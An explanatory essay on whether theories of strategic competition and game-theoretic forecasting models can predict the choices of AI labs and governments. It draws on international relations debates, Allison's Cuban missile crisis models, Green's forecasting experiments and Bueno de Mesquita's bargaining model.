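# Can theory predict the strategic choices of AI labs and governments?

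## What it means to predict a choice from structure

Theories of strategic competition explain the behaviour of firms and governments by the situation they face, including how many rivals they have, how strong those rivals are and what each side gains by moving first. Economists built these theories for markets, and political scientists built them for relations between states. People who study artificial intelligence now borrow from both to describe the companies that develop the most capable AI systems ("labs") and the governments that regulate, fund and buy from them. They usually conclude that competition pushes everyone to hurry. Whether these theories can also predict which of several options a particular lab or government will choose is a harder question.

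Suppose a lab tests a new model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks. The model would sell, and a rival is perhaps two months behind. The lab's managers have at least four options. They can release the model to everyone. They can restrict it by selling only to vetted customers or by blocking the dangerous skill. They can delay its release while engineers build safeguards, or stop work on it altogether.

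An observer may know every pressure on those managers and still not know what they will do. Competition from the rival is a reason not to stop or delay for long, but it is hardly a reason to prefer full release to restriction, because a restricted product also brings in money and keeps the lab competitive. Fear of lawsuits or new regulation is a reason against full release, but it is equally consistent with restriction, delay and stopping. Together, these pressures make stopping look unlikely and full release look unattractive. That leaves restriction and delay, which differ greatly for a customer, regulator or competitor who has to plan around the decision.

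A *structural theory* explains behaviour by an actor's position and incentives (rivals, power, payoffs) and leaves out who the decision-makers are. The *feasible set* contains the options an actor could take at a given moment without being stopped or ruining itself. *Selection* is choosing one option from that set. If pressure is so strong that only one feasible option remains, a structural theory predicts the choice. If two or more remain, the forecaster has to add something, and people disagree about what to add and whether the result still counts as a prediction from structure.

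### The argument over states

Among political scientists, the firmest denial that structure predicts a state's particular choices came from Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the best-known structural theory of world politics. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) wrote that his theory, known as neorealism, explains why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences. It treats each state as a single actor that wants to survive. A theory of foreign policy would have to explain why states in similar positions behave differently, and for that it would have to account for their internal differences.

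Waltz borrowed the distinction from economics. In a perfectly competitive market, every firm faces the same situation, and firms that fail to respond to it go out of business. An economist can therefore predict, without knowing anything about the individual firms, that all mouse catchers will adopt a better mousetrap once somebody invents one. In an oligopoly, a market with only a few large sellers, the sellers can manipulate the market and manoeuvre around one another, so the theorist can offer useful generalisations about them but "nothing for sure". Waltz took oligopoly as his model for world politics. The analogy extends easily to frontier AI, which also has few leading developers.

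Waltz was answering the political scientist Colin Elman, whose *Horses for Courses* (1996) asked why neorealist theories should not also serve as theories of foreign policy. Elman listed several ways to make them do so, including sharpening the concepts, keeping the theory as it stands and accepting probabilistic predictions, or adding a few domestic variables. Stephen Walt had sharpened the concepts when he proposed that states form alliances against threats and not simply against power. Waltz replied that threats and motives are facts about particular states, so a theory that includes them is a different theory. He also objected to adding variables, because a theory is more than a collection of variables and someone has to show how the new one fits. He thought that people make predictions by using a theory together with a great deal of other information and good judgment.

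Waltz and Elman disagree less than their tone suggests. Waltz allows that theory, combined with information and judgment, may produce a forecast. Elman, as quoted in Mearsheimer (2009), *Reckless States and Realism*, holds that neorealist theories may be used for foreign policy as long as they don't make too many wrong predictions. Elman's standard is more useful to a forecaster because wrong predictions can be counted. But Waltz's point still holds. If a forecast comes out right, part of the credit belongs to the added information, and nobody can tell how much without also scoring a forecast made from the theory alone.

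Waltz named a condition under which a structural theory predicts behaviour: external pressures must dominate a state's internal disposition. He said this seldom happens but gave no count. In Mearsheimer's summary, Barry Posen holds that states follow the logic of power when others seriously threaten them, and that their militaries' organisational habits take over when the threat is low. Walt, Craig and colleagues (2016) debated Waltz's legacy in *Article Review Forum 59*, and Walt, a former student of Waltz, explained American policy after the Cold War along similar lines. No rival could check the United States, so ideology and interest groups gained influence over its decisions. If the analogy between states and companies holds, outsiders should find it harder to predict a lab with money and a comfortable lead than a lab about to lose its customers, and people can test this.

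John Mearsheimer, himself a realist, attacked the division between the two kinds of theory on different grounds. Waltz declined to assume that states act rationally, because he saw too many great powers behave foolishly. He therefore claimed to explain only outcomes, such as the recurrent formation of alliances against an aggressor, and not the behaviour of individual states. Mearsheimer argued that because a handful of great powers produce those outcomes, a theory that cannot predict what these states will do is unlikely to predict the outcomes reliably. His main example is the 1930s, when Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to combine effectively against Germany. A coalition eventually formed and won, but Hitler nearly forced the Soviet Union out of the war in the autumn of 1941. Had he succeeded, Mearsheimer thinks, Germany would have dominated Europe.

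This objection is strong for great powers and frontier labs but weak for crowded markets. When many actors contribute to an outcome, their errors can cancel out, which makes the outcome easier to predict than the choices behind it. For example, the price of bread in a town with fifty bakeries is fairly easy to forecast, even though nobody can forecast which bakery will overprice its bread next week. With three or four actors, the errors don't average out in this way. The objection leaves open whether behaviour is predictable, but it does mean that a theorist who gives up on predicting behaviour in a small contest cannot fall back on predicting outcomes.

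### When rational actors have two stable outcomes

Mearsheimer thinks that realists who assume rational actors should be able to explain behaviour and outcomes with one theory, since foolish policies then become the exception. But this assumption doesn't always repair the theory, because even perfectly rational actors can face a situation in which rationality doesn't settle the choice, as a small game shows.

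Two labs each decide whether to be careful (test thoroughly, release late) or fast. The numbers below are invented. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's, and higher is better.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 4 from care and 3 from speed, so care is better. If Lab B is fast, Lab A gets 0 from care and 2 from speed, so speed is better. The same holds for Lab B with the roles exchanged. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. "Both careful" meets that definition and so does "both fast". The game has *multiple equilibria*, which means that the payoffs alone do not determine which one will occur. (There is a further equilibrium in which each lab randomises and is careful two times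 in three, but the slightest change in either side's expectations upsets it.)

Lab A's best choice depends on how likely its managers think Lab B is to be careful. If they put that probability at *p*, care earns Lab A 4*p* on average, and speed earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Care is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 2/3. With the same payoffs, then, managers should be careful if they put *p* at 70% and fast if they put it at 60%. A public promise or an old grudge between the two chief executives might move *p* across that threshold, but neither appears in the table.

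A structural theorist can still predict that the two labs in this game will make the same choice once each correctly expects what the other will do. This rules out half the possible outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the labs will choose care or speed.

Other races have only one equilibrium. If the reward for being fast against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, speed becomes the better choice whatever the other lab does. "Both fast" is then the only equilibrium, even though both labs would prefer "both careful". Game theorists call this version the prisoner's dilemma, and here the payoffs do determine the choice. The prediction therefore depends on whether the managers value beating a careful rival more or less than both labs being careful. Outsiders can rarely observe that, and the managers may not have worked it out themselves. Formal models of the AI race choose their payoffs more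 carefully than this table does, and how well game theorists have predicted real disputes is a separate, empirical question.

### Rational actor, routine or bargain

When structure leaves several options open, something else must determine which one is chosen. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) gives the classic set of rival explanations, all applied to one decision. In October 1962, American reconnaissance photographs revealed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy chose to blockade the island after his advisers had weighed that option against five others: doing nothing, applying diplomatic pressure, secretly approaching the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, invading, or destroying the missiles with a limited ("surgical") air strike.

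Allison thinks most analysts explain such a decision with a *rational policy model*. They treat the government as one person with one set of goals who picks the option with the best consequences. On this account, the government chose the blockade because it was firm without being rash and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The model can be used to predict that, in general, an option becomes less likely as its drawbacks grow. The weakness is in how analysts use it, because they start from what a government did and look for a goal that would make the act sensible. A capable analyst could have explained an air strike the same way. Kennedy and most of his advisers initially preferred the air strike, so a forecaster who reasoned on the first day from what they thought best might well have predicted the wrong choice.

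An analyst using the *organisational process model* looks at routines, because the model treats a government as a loose collection of large organisations whose leaders can order only what those organisations already know how to do. Allison's best illustration is the air strike. Air Force planners began from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed bombing the missile sites, storage depots, airports and even the artillery facing an American naval base. The general in charge told Kennedy that he could guarantee no more than 90% success in a limited strike. Planners assumed that extensive bombing was necessary partly because American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, somebody checked and found that moving the missiles took six days, so the limited strike became an option again. For a week, the manuals' classification had helped to narrow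 the president's options more than necessary.

This model also has the simplest forecasting rule of the three, which is to expect that what an organisation does tomorrow will differ only slightly from what it does today.

The *bureaucratic politics model* treats the decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and degrees of influence. Kennedy had declared in September that he would act if the Soviet Union put offensive weapons in Cuba, so he personally could no longer do nothing. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, at first argued that the missiles changed little, but he supported the blockade when he saw that the president wanted a strong response. The president's brother Robert compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor, and Kennedy's counsel Theodore Sorensen joined them. Kennedy trusted these advisers most and was less at ease with the men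 who supported the air strike. Robert Kennedy later said that if any of six of the fourteen people involved had been president, the world might have blown up. Allison calls the outcome a coincidence of several factors and thinks the strike might have gone ahead if any one of them had been absent.

A forecaster needs different evidence for each of the three accounts to predict what the lab with the dangerous model will do. Under the rational-actor account, the forecaster estimates what each option is worth to the company. Under the routine account, they find out how the lab handled its last launch and which safeguards its engineers can already switch on. Under the bargaining account, they need to know who is taking part in the decision and what they have promised to whom. The bargaining account of the 1962 missile crisis is the richest of the three, but it is also the hardest to use in advance,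 because Allison built it from memoirs and interviews published afterward. The rule about routine is crude but needs only a public record.

It is doubtful how much the Cuban case proves. Allison described his accounts as exercises in generating hypotheses, not testing them, and three accounts of one event cannot show which model forecasts best. In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Bendor and Hammond examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of the book in 1999. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein contends that this edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved. The models are safest when used as a checklist of factors that might drive a choice.

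### How to score a forecast of a choice

A skilled writer can fit almost any theory to a choice after the event. For example, in the forum by Walt and colleagues, Campbell Craig counts the peaceful Soviet collapse against structural realism because the theory failed to predict it. Walt credits Waltz with remarkable foresight for asking in 1979 whether the Soviet Union could keep up with the United States. Both readings are defensible because Waltz's question included no date, list of possible outcomes or probability.

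A forecast that others can check needs a closed list of options, a deadline and *resolution criteria*. The list is closed if exactly one option will turn out true, and it can include "none of the above". Resolution criteria are the wording that determines whether a forecast question counts as yes or no, and they are harder to write than they sound. For example, they have to cover whether a lab that gives its new model to forty partner companies has released it or restricted it, and whether a lab that misses a launch date by two weeks and blames a software fault has delayed for safety. Forecasters who settle such points afterwards tend to settle them in their own favour.

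One way to judge a forecast is to compare it with random guessing, which is right one time in *k* when there are *k* options. A theorist who picks correctly among four options a quarter of the time has therefore shown no skill. A more demanding comparison is the *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. If labs had released the model in seven of ten comparable situations, anyone could put 70% on release without a theory. With so few cases, though, people will argue over which ones are comparable.

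The standard measure for probability forecasts, the *Brier score*, comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to check forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who answers 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

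Say that a forecaster assigns probabilities to the four options of the lab, and the managers then restrict the model:

| Option | Probability | What happened | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| Restrict | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4900 |
| Delay | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Stop | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The four squared differences add up to 0.765, and their average is about 0.191. Someone who knew nothing and put 25% on each option would have scored 0.1875, which is slightly better. (Some authors add the squared differences without averaging, which makes every score here four times as large but doesn't change the ranking.) But if labs in this position do release half the time, restrict 30% of the time, and so on, as the forecaster predicted, the forecaster would average about 0.159 over many such cases. Putting 25% on each option would still score 0.1875, so the forecaster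 has an advantage that a single decision can easily hide.

For the same reason, one surprise does not refute a forecast of 10%. Someone who makes twenty independent forecasts at 10% should expect about two of the events to occur, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Six occurring would be a serious problem, because that many would occur only about 1% of the time if the 10% probabilities were accurate. A single surprise is still some evidence. If one forecaster gave the event 40% and another gave it 10%, an onlooker should shift some confidence toward the first, who considered it four times as likely.

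That arithmetic assumes the cases are independent, which fits the decisions of AI labs and governments poorly. A few actors make these decisions, often in response to one another, so twenty decisions may provide no more evidence than five or six independent ones.

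## Tests of game theory on real disputes and policy decisions

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Researchers have compared forecasts by game theorists, and by models built on game theory, with real decisions, and the results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, game theorists were no better than students at predicting how real disputes ended. Yet a computer model based on game theory reportedly gave the CIA correct forecasts about nine times in ten. Much of the gap arises because the researchers set different tasks, supplied different information and defined a correct forecast differently.

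### Game theorists, students and role-players

When the New Zealand government split up its electricity-generating business in 1999, executives at a private competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave. They played the rival managers in mock trading sessions, but the results were so unlike what they thought sensible that they ignored them and tried game theory instead. One manager recalled that game theory was no help at all and that the role-play had already shown them what was going to happen. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) recounts this episode and tests whether role-play also predicts decisions better than game theory in other conflicts.

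Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, first searched the literature for earlier tests and wrote to 474 addresses for game theorists, asking for evidence that their methods predict real conflicts. He received eighteen replies, some of them automatic, and none contained evidence he considered substantive.

He then chose six conflicts in which a few decision-makers had a lot at stake. Nurses had gone on strike over a pay offer, and American football players were fighting team owners over their share of revenue. Dutch artists wanted money from their government. Managers at British Steel disagreed about buying expensive new plant, and an appliance maker proposed selling its goods through supermarkets. In the sixth, a drug company's board had interests opposed to those of the people who took its drug Panalba. Participants read an account of a conflict, usually with the names disguised, and picked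 the decision they thought most likely from three to six options.

Green compared three ways of making the forecast. He emailed 558 game theorists, of whom 21 took part and made 99 forecasts. Other participants, mostly students, made 207 forecasts using only their own judgement. Another 933 people, also mostly students, produced 158 forecasts by *simulated interaction*, in which people play the parties and their decision becomes the forecast. In the nurses' dispute, for example, two participants played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The others had to accept the mediator if they had not settled within half an hour. Eighteen of the 22 groups reached the same agreement as the real parties.

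On average across the six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37% of the time, untrained participants using their own judgement 28%, and role-players who acted out the conflicts 64%. Random choice would have been right 27% of the time. The game theorists therefore appeared to do modestly better than the untrained participants and much worse than the role-players.

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting scholar at the Wharton School, doubted even the modest advantage. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), he argued that the design favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, they knew that Green would publish their names, and they presumably wanted their subject to look good. Many of the students were captive audiences in lecture theatres and had little experience of such disputes. General experience might explain any advantage the game theorists had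 just as well as game theory does.

Armstrong also noted that much of the game theorists' advantage over the students came from the Panalba case, in which 84% of the game theorists' forecasts were correct. Without it, they scored 28%, the same as random choice and one point above the students, while the role-players scored 61%. Armstrong left the case out because it involved no interaction, since the drug's consumers took no part in the board's decision. He had argued before Green's study that role-playing suits conflicts in which the parties interact, so he did not invent this reason to justify the exclusion. Still, the exclusion removed the only conflict in which game theorists had beaten role-players.

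Armstrong was not neutral either. Four of the six conflicts and many of the role-play results came from his own earlier research. He also disclosed that, before peer review, he had told Green the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. These connections make a replication by sceptics more desirable, and Armstrong himself called for one, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

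The Panalba case deserves attention even though it was excluded. The economist Herbert Gintis had written that people calculate their own interest, as economic theory assumes, when they face an anonymous market, but behave quite differently when they deal with one another directly. He told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Panalba's directors were deciding about strangers, and they did calculate their own interest. An AI lab that decides alone whether to sell a risky product is in a similar position, so its incentives may predict its choice better than they would in a pay dispute. This is only one case, though, and Gintis thought ordinary economic models could handle such situations without game theory.

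### The second round

Some commentators on the first study suggested that Green had picked the wrong kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore used published applications to identify the kinds game theorists considered suitable. These included fights over a shared resource, responses to a new competitor, and repeated contests between a few parties who know each other well. He added three suitable cases: a 1975 dispute over a dam on the Euphrates that brought Iraq and Syria close to war, the telephone company Alltel's 2001 attempt to take over its smaller rival CenturyTel, and an employee's complaint about her pay grade.

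Green dropped Panalba, combined the new cases with the other five and added more forecasts by untrained participants. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and government | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
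| Supermarket sales plan | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Euphrates dam | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Game theorists forecast the new conflicts more accurately than the old ones, averaging 39% against 26%, which gives the complaint about case selection some support. But the 39% combines 75% on the dam with zero on the takeover. Overall, the game theorists were no more accurate than students. Those with at least five years' experience in the field were right 29% of the time, compared with 38% for those with less. Spending longer on a forecast did not make it more accurate.

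These results would have surprised most of the people Green consulted. Before giving talks on the subject, he asked 77 academics, students, managers and others what accuracy they expected. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction and 30% for novices.

Combining the forecasts for each conflict widened the gap. The role-playing groups' most common decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. Averaging out individual errors helps only if the forecasters already tend towards the right answer.

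### What the experiments leave open

Green tested game theorists rather than game theory itself, and he found no sign that any of them had built a formal model. In the first study, he had five economics students read the experts' explanations and rate how far each one had applied game theory, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. With 97 forecasts, that gap could easily be luck, or it could be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. The game theorists in that study spent about 40 minutes on each problem, while a consultant hired by one of the parties would have spent far longer and asked for facts missing from the written account.

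However, the participants knew that Green was assessing game theory, so they had a reason to build a formal model if they thought it would improve their answers. Six people declined to take part because they thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to such problems, and four declined because they wanted more information.

Erev, Roth and colleagues point out that conventional experiments are good at showing that a theory is false, since a single well-chosen example can do that. A forecaster needs to know how often a theory comes close, which takes a representative sample of cases. The eight conflicts are not such a sample, since they were chosen partly because good accounts of them existed. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight, which would happen by luck only once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good. This is strong evidence that simulated interaction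 was better for these conflicts, but weaker evidence that it would be better for others.

The use of students is a less serious problem than it appears. In eight of the seventeen groups that played the steel managers, Green gave people roles that seemed to suit them, with "natural leaders" as chairman and quantitative experts in the financial roles. Five of those eight groups made the correct decision, as did five of the other nine. He also had two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators play the nurses' dispute. Neither group settled in the time available, but both named the right outcome when he asked how the dispute would have ended. There is no sign in these tiny samples that casting matters much, though the same may not hold for secretive decisions about advanced AI.

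The lists of options are more troubling because, for six of the eight conflicts, Green or his colleagues wrote them after the dispute had ended. Every method got the same help, so this probably doesn't explain why role-players did best, but it may have raised all the scores. In a live dispute, someone has to think of the options first, and the parties may settle on one that nobody listed. Even with hindsight, the lists were imperfect. Green asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, and most thought that no option completely matched the decision in three of the conflicts.

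### Forecasting from similar cases

*Structured analogies*, a cheaper method than simulated interaction, also beat the game theorists. An expert names past conflicts that resemble the current one, judges how similar they are and bases a forecast on their outcomes. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a doctoral thesis (Green, 2003), tested the method on the same eight conflicts. Forty-one experts on conflict made 60 solo forecasts with structured analogies, and 45% were correct. They also made 96 solo forecasts with unaided judgement, and about a third were correct, roughly the same as for the game theorists.

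That last figure is relevant to Armstrong's suspicion that the game theorists owed their small lead to experience. People who knew a lot about conflicts but used no formal method did about as well as people who knew game theory. Neither kind of expertise improved accuracy much, but a disciplined comparison with earlier cases seems to have helped. However, experts can use this method only when they know of a comparable case, and such disputes may be easier to predict. The method is close to using a base rate, except that the expert chooses a few similar cases instead of counting a whole class. AI labs have made few comparable decisions, so a few cases may be all that forecasters have.

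### A model of bargaining over a single number

The strongest claims for game theory as a forecasting tool concern a model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University. Experts estimate a few numbers about each participant rather than guess the outcome, and a computer simulates the bargaining. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes both the original model and its successor.

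The user represents the disputed issue as a scale, for instance from 0 to 100. Experts then estimate three things for every actor. *Position* is the point on the scale that the actor currently argues for. *Influence* is how much the actor could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as possible. *Salience* is how much priority the actor gives the issue. An influential actor with little interest in the issue may count for less than a weaker one that cares about it a lot.

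Consider an invented bill on audits of AI systems, where 0 means no audits and 100 means an independent audit before every release.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 20 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Legislative leaders | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Safety campaigners | 90 | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |

One simple forecast is the weighted mean. Multiplying each position by its weight gives 900, 900 and 1,440, which total 3,240. Dividing by the total weight of 76 gives about 43, a law requiring moderately strict audits. Another forecast is the weighted median, the position where the weights, added up from the low end of the line, reach half the total. Half of 76 is 38, and the developers alone have 45, so the weighted median is their position, 20.

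Both numbers come from the same estimates, so the forecast depends on the rule for combining them. The median makes sense if the side with more than half the weight can impose its position, while the mean makes more sense if everyone gets concessions in proportion to their weight. The table doesn't show which rule the legislature follows.

The median can also be very sensitive to the experts' estimates. If they put the developers' salience at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the developers' weight falls to 30 out of 61, just under half, so the median jumps from 20 to 60, while the mean moves only from 43 to 48. Misjudging how much one group of companies cares about the bill can change the forecast from a weak law to a fairly strong one.

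Bueno de Mesquita's models go beyond these averages by simulating the interaction between each pair of actors. In the original version, an actor decides whether to challenge another's position. The target gives in with a probability of one minus its salience, so campaigners with a salience of 0.8 would give in to the developers 20% of the time. If the target resists, the result depends on the two sides' relative power, including the support each expects from others.

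The 2011 article contains a formula for that last step, taken from the newer version. Each actor backs the side it prefers, with a force equal to its weight multiplied by the strength of its preference. Suppose an actor's satisfaction falls by 0.01 for every point of distance from its own position. The developers then prefer 20 to 90 by 0.7, which gives their side a force of 31.5. The campaigners prefer 90 to 20 by the same amount, which gives their side a force of 11.2. The legislative leaders, at 60, are slightly closer to 90 than to 20, so they add 1.5 to the campaigners' side. The developers have 31.5 of the total force of 44.2, so they would win an open fight 71% of the time. Allowing for the chance that the campaigners give in at once, a challenge has about a 77% chance of success.

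The developers compare that gamble with leaving the campaigners alone. The original model assumes a 50% chance that nothing changes if they wait. If the campaigners move without pressure, they move towards the weighted median, which here is the developers' own position. Waiting might therefore serve the developers quite well, and their choice depends on how they value each result. The computer repeats the calculation for every ordered pair of actors, six times for three actors and 380 times for twenty.

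In the newer model, actors exchange proposals and can threaten one another. Each is unsure whether a rival prefers compromise to coercion, and whether it would fight back under pressure. The model represents these uncertainties as probabilities, which start at 50% and are revised with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Actors look one round ahead, and each actor's next position is a weighted mean of the credible proposals it has received. The simulation stops when, by the model's projection, another round would leave the actors worse off on average.

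The newer version also needs a fourth estimate, which Bueno de Mesquita calls resolve or flexibility. A score of 0 means an actor would rather lose than give up its position, and 100 means it would accept any deal.

Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model combines game theory with what he calls heuristic rules, for example to estimate the costs of coercion and to change each actor's influence and salience between rounds. Others can run the versions of the program he put online, but his article does not give all of these rules, so readers cannot reconstruct a forecast from the article alone. Nor can they tell how much of a forecast's accuracy comes from the equilibrium calculations and how much from the heuristic rules.

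### The 90% figure

Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, evaluated the original model in the 1990s. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Feder's evaluations cover more than 1,700 cases and put the model's accuracy at about 90%. Bueno de Mesquita admits that the meaning of this number is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments do not specify how accuracy was measured.

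In *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to critics of his own experiments, Green (2002) pointed out that the CIA analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time, so by that measure running the model had added nothing.

Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half of Feder's results. Feder distinguished forecasts that were on target, meaning near the right outcome, from those that hit the "bull's eye". The model and the analysts were both on target about 90% of the time, but the model hit the bull's eye in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the analysts. Feder also reported that when the two disagreed, the model was right.

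This answer is good but limited. It means the model's advantage was precision. The well-known 90% figure is the wrong measure of that advantage, because any forecaster who can see roughly where a negotiation is heading would score well on the looser measure. The answer also suggests that the analysts knew the relevant facts but combined them poorly in their heads.

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that knowing a lot about a country or subject did not make experts' unaided forecasts accurate. He was also sceptical of Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts in a later review. A 90% hit rate means little, he wrote, without knowing how hard the questions were, since a meteorologist can do at least as well by predicting no rain in Phoenix. Someone who always predicts war will also predict every war that occurs. Tetlock did not think outperforming individual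 experts was a great feat either, because averaging their forecasts usually does so too. He still called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive.

In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) replied with a list of questions that the CIA had used the model to answer, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what the Philippines would do about American military bases and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These questions were not easy, but the CIA has kept the dates of the forecasts secret, so outsiders cannot check how much the analysts already knew when the model ran.

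Forecasts published before the event are better evidence, and Bueno de Mesquita says that he and others have published hundreds. One example he gives is his prediction, in a book, that the 2009 Copenhagen summit would fail, which he says went against mainstream opinion at the time. He assessed that forecast himself in an epilogue to the paperback, though he invited readers to make their own assessments. Independent scoring of every published forecast, including the forgotten ones, would be better evidence than any list of successes.

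Tetlock also used a newspaper competition to question whether game theory predicts behaviour at all. The *Financial Times* asked readers to choose a number between 0 and 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average choice. If everyone chose at random, the average would be 50 and the best answer about 33. A reader who expects others to choose 33 should choose 22, one who expects 22 should choose 15, and so on down to the equilibrium of 0. The winning number was about 18.

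Bueno de Mesquita thought this was an unfair test, since readers wanted to win a trip and had reason to avoid a number that many others would choose. He showed that readers who spread their answers over the first four or five steps of the reasoning would average between 17 and 20. That fits the result, but he already knew the result when he chose the number of steps. A forecaster would have had to know in advance how far readers would carry the reasoning, which can't be worked out from the rules of the game.

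### Against simpler forecasts

Tetlock wanted the model compared with simpler alternatives, and researchers have done this for European Union decisions. Robert Thomson and colleagues assembled 162 disputed issues with estimates of each participant's position and salience. The political scientist Christopher Achen analysed them and found that the weighted mean, as calculated above for the audit bill, predicted outcomes at least as well as any of the complex bargaining models. Bueno de Mesquita tested his newer model against the weighted mean on these issues and nine more for which Thomson had obtained expert estimates of resolve.

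The table gives the size of the error on a 100-point scale, with all participants given equal influence. The first number in each cell is the median error and the second is the mean error.

| Issues | Newer model | Original model | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with estimates of resolve | 7.7 / 8.9 | 18.5 / 21.5 | 12.5 / 11.8 | 20.0 / 29.4 |
| 37 without an existing policy to fall back on | 8.2 / 16.9 | 10.0 / 29.4 | 8.6 / 19.4 | 5.0 / 19.8 |
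| 111 on new legislation | 12.9 / 23.4 | 20.0 / 31.1 | 14.5 / 23.8 | 20.0 / 27.9 |
| All 162 | 12.7 / 22.8 | 20.5 / 30.2 | 14.4 / 22.5 | 20.0 / 28.2 |

The original model, the one behind the CIA figures, did worse here than the weighted mean of its own inputs. On the full set, the simulated bargaining raised the mean error from 22.5 to 30.2. The newer model did about as well as the weighted mean on the full set and somewhat better on the 37 issues without a fallback. Its only clear success was on the nine issues with estimates of resolve.

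When Bueno de Mesquita removed the estimates of resolve and set everyone's resolve to 50, the newer model's mean error on the nine issues rose from 8.9 to about 22, nearly twice that of the weighted mean. The extra accuracy therefore depended on an expert's knowledge of who was prepared to give way. Bargaining may depend on exactly this information, and a good model should use it. But nine issues is a very small sample, and the weighted mean had no comparable way to use the estimates. A fairer test would also give them to a simple formula.

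Bueno de Mesquita has a reasonable defence of the weaker results. He designed his models for situations where actors may coerce one another, whereas EU members negotiate repeatedly and often trade support on one issue for support on another. He also had to run the models on the 162 issues without estimates of resolve. He expected the model to do better on the 37 issues without a fallback because members had more reason to use their leverage there, and by mean error it did. But the plain weighted median had the lowest median error on those issues. On the full set, Gerald Schneider and colleagues had reported a bargaining model with a mean error of 19.5, lower than that of any model in the table.

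Another test in Bueno de Mesquita's reply used data from 1980 on about a hundred countries to predict how democratic each would be in every year until 2008. He compared the model's predictions with the simple assumption that nothing would change. In the 1980s, that assumption was much more accurate, with a mean error of 8 points against the model's 16. After 2000, the model was more accurate, with a mean error of 19 points against 29. He concluded that the model had predicted changes too early. But he built this newer model long after the Cold War had ended and many countries had become more democratic. His knowledge of the outcome could have influenced its design, even though the inputs dated from 1980.

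### Where theory helped

Much of the conflict between Green's results and Feder's comes from how they scored forecasts. In the football dispute, 88% of the game theorists correctly predicted a strike, but only 29% chose the correct length, which is the accuracy Green published for that case. The same forecasts might have scored 88% on a looser measure like Feder's "on target", but random guessing would have scored 75%, because three of the four options were strikes of some length. Green also tried a more forgiving measure, in which five raters scored every option for how useful it would have been as a forecast. The game theorists averaged 4.3 out of 10, against 4.1 for random choice and 6.6 for simulated interaction.

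Accuracy also depends on information. Green's game theorists had a written account of the dispute and had to infer what each party wanted and how far it would go. Bueno de Mesquita starts from experts' estimates of both. These estimates contain the facts about particular actors that Waltz kept out of his theory, and the success of the weighted mean suggests that most of the accuracy comes from them. Bueno de Mesquita fairly points out that theory still helped to determine which facts to collect.

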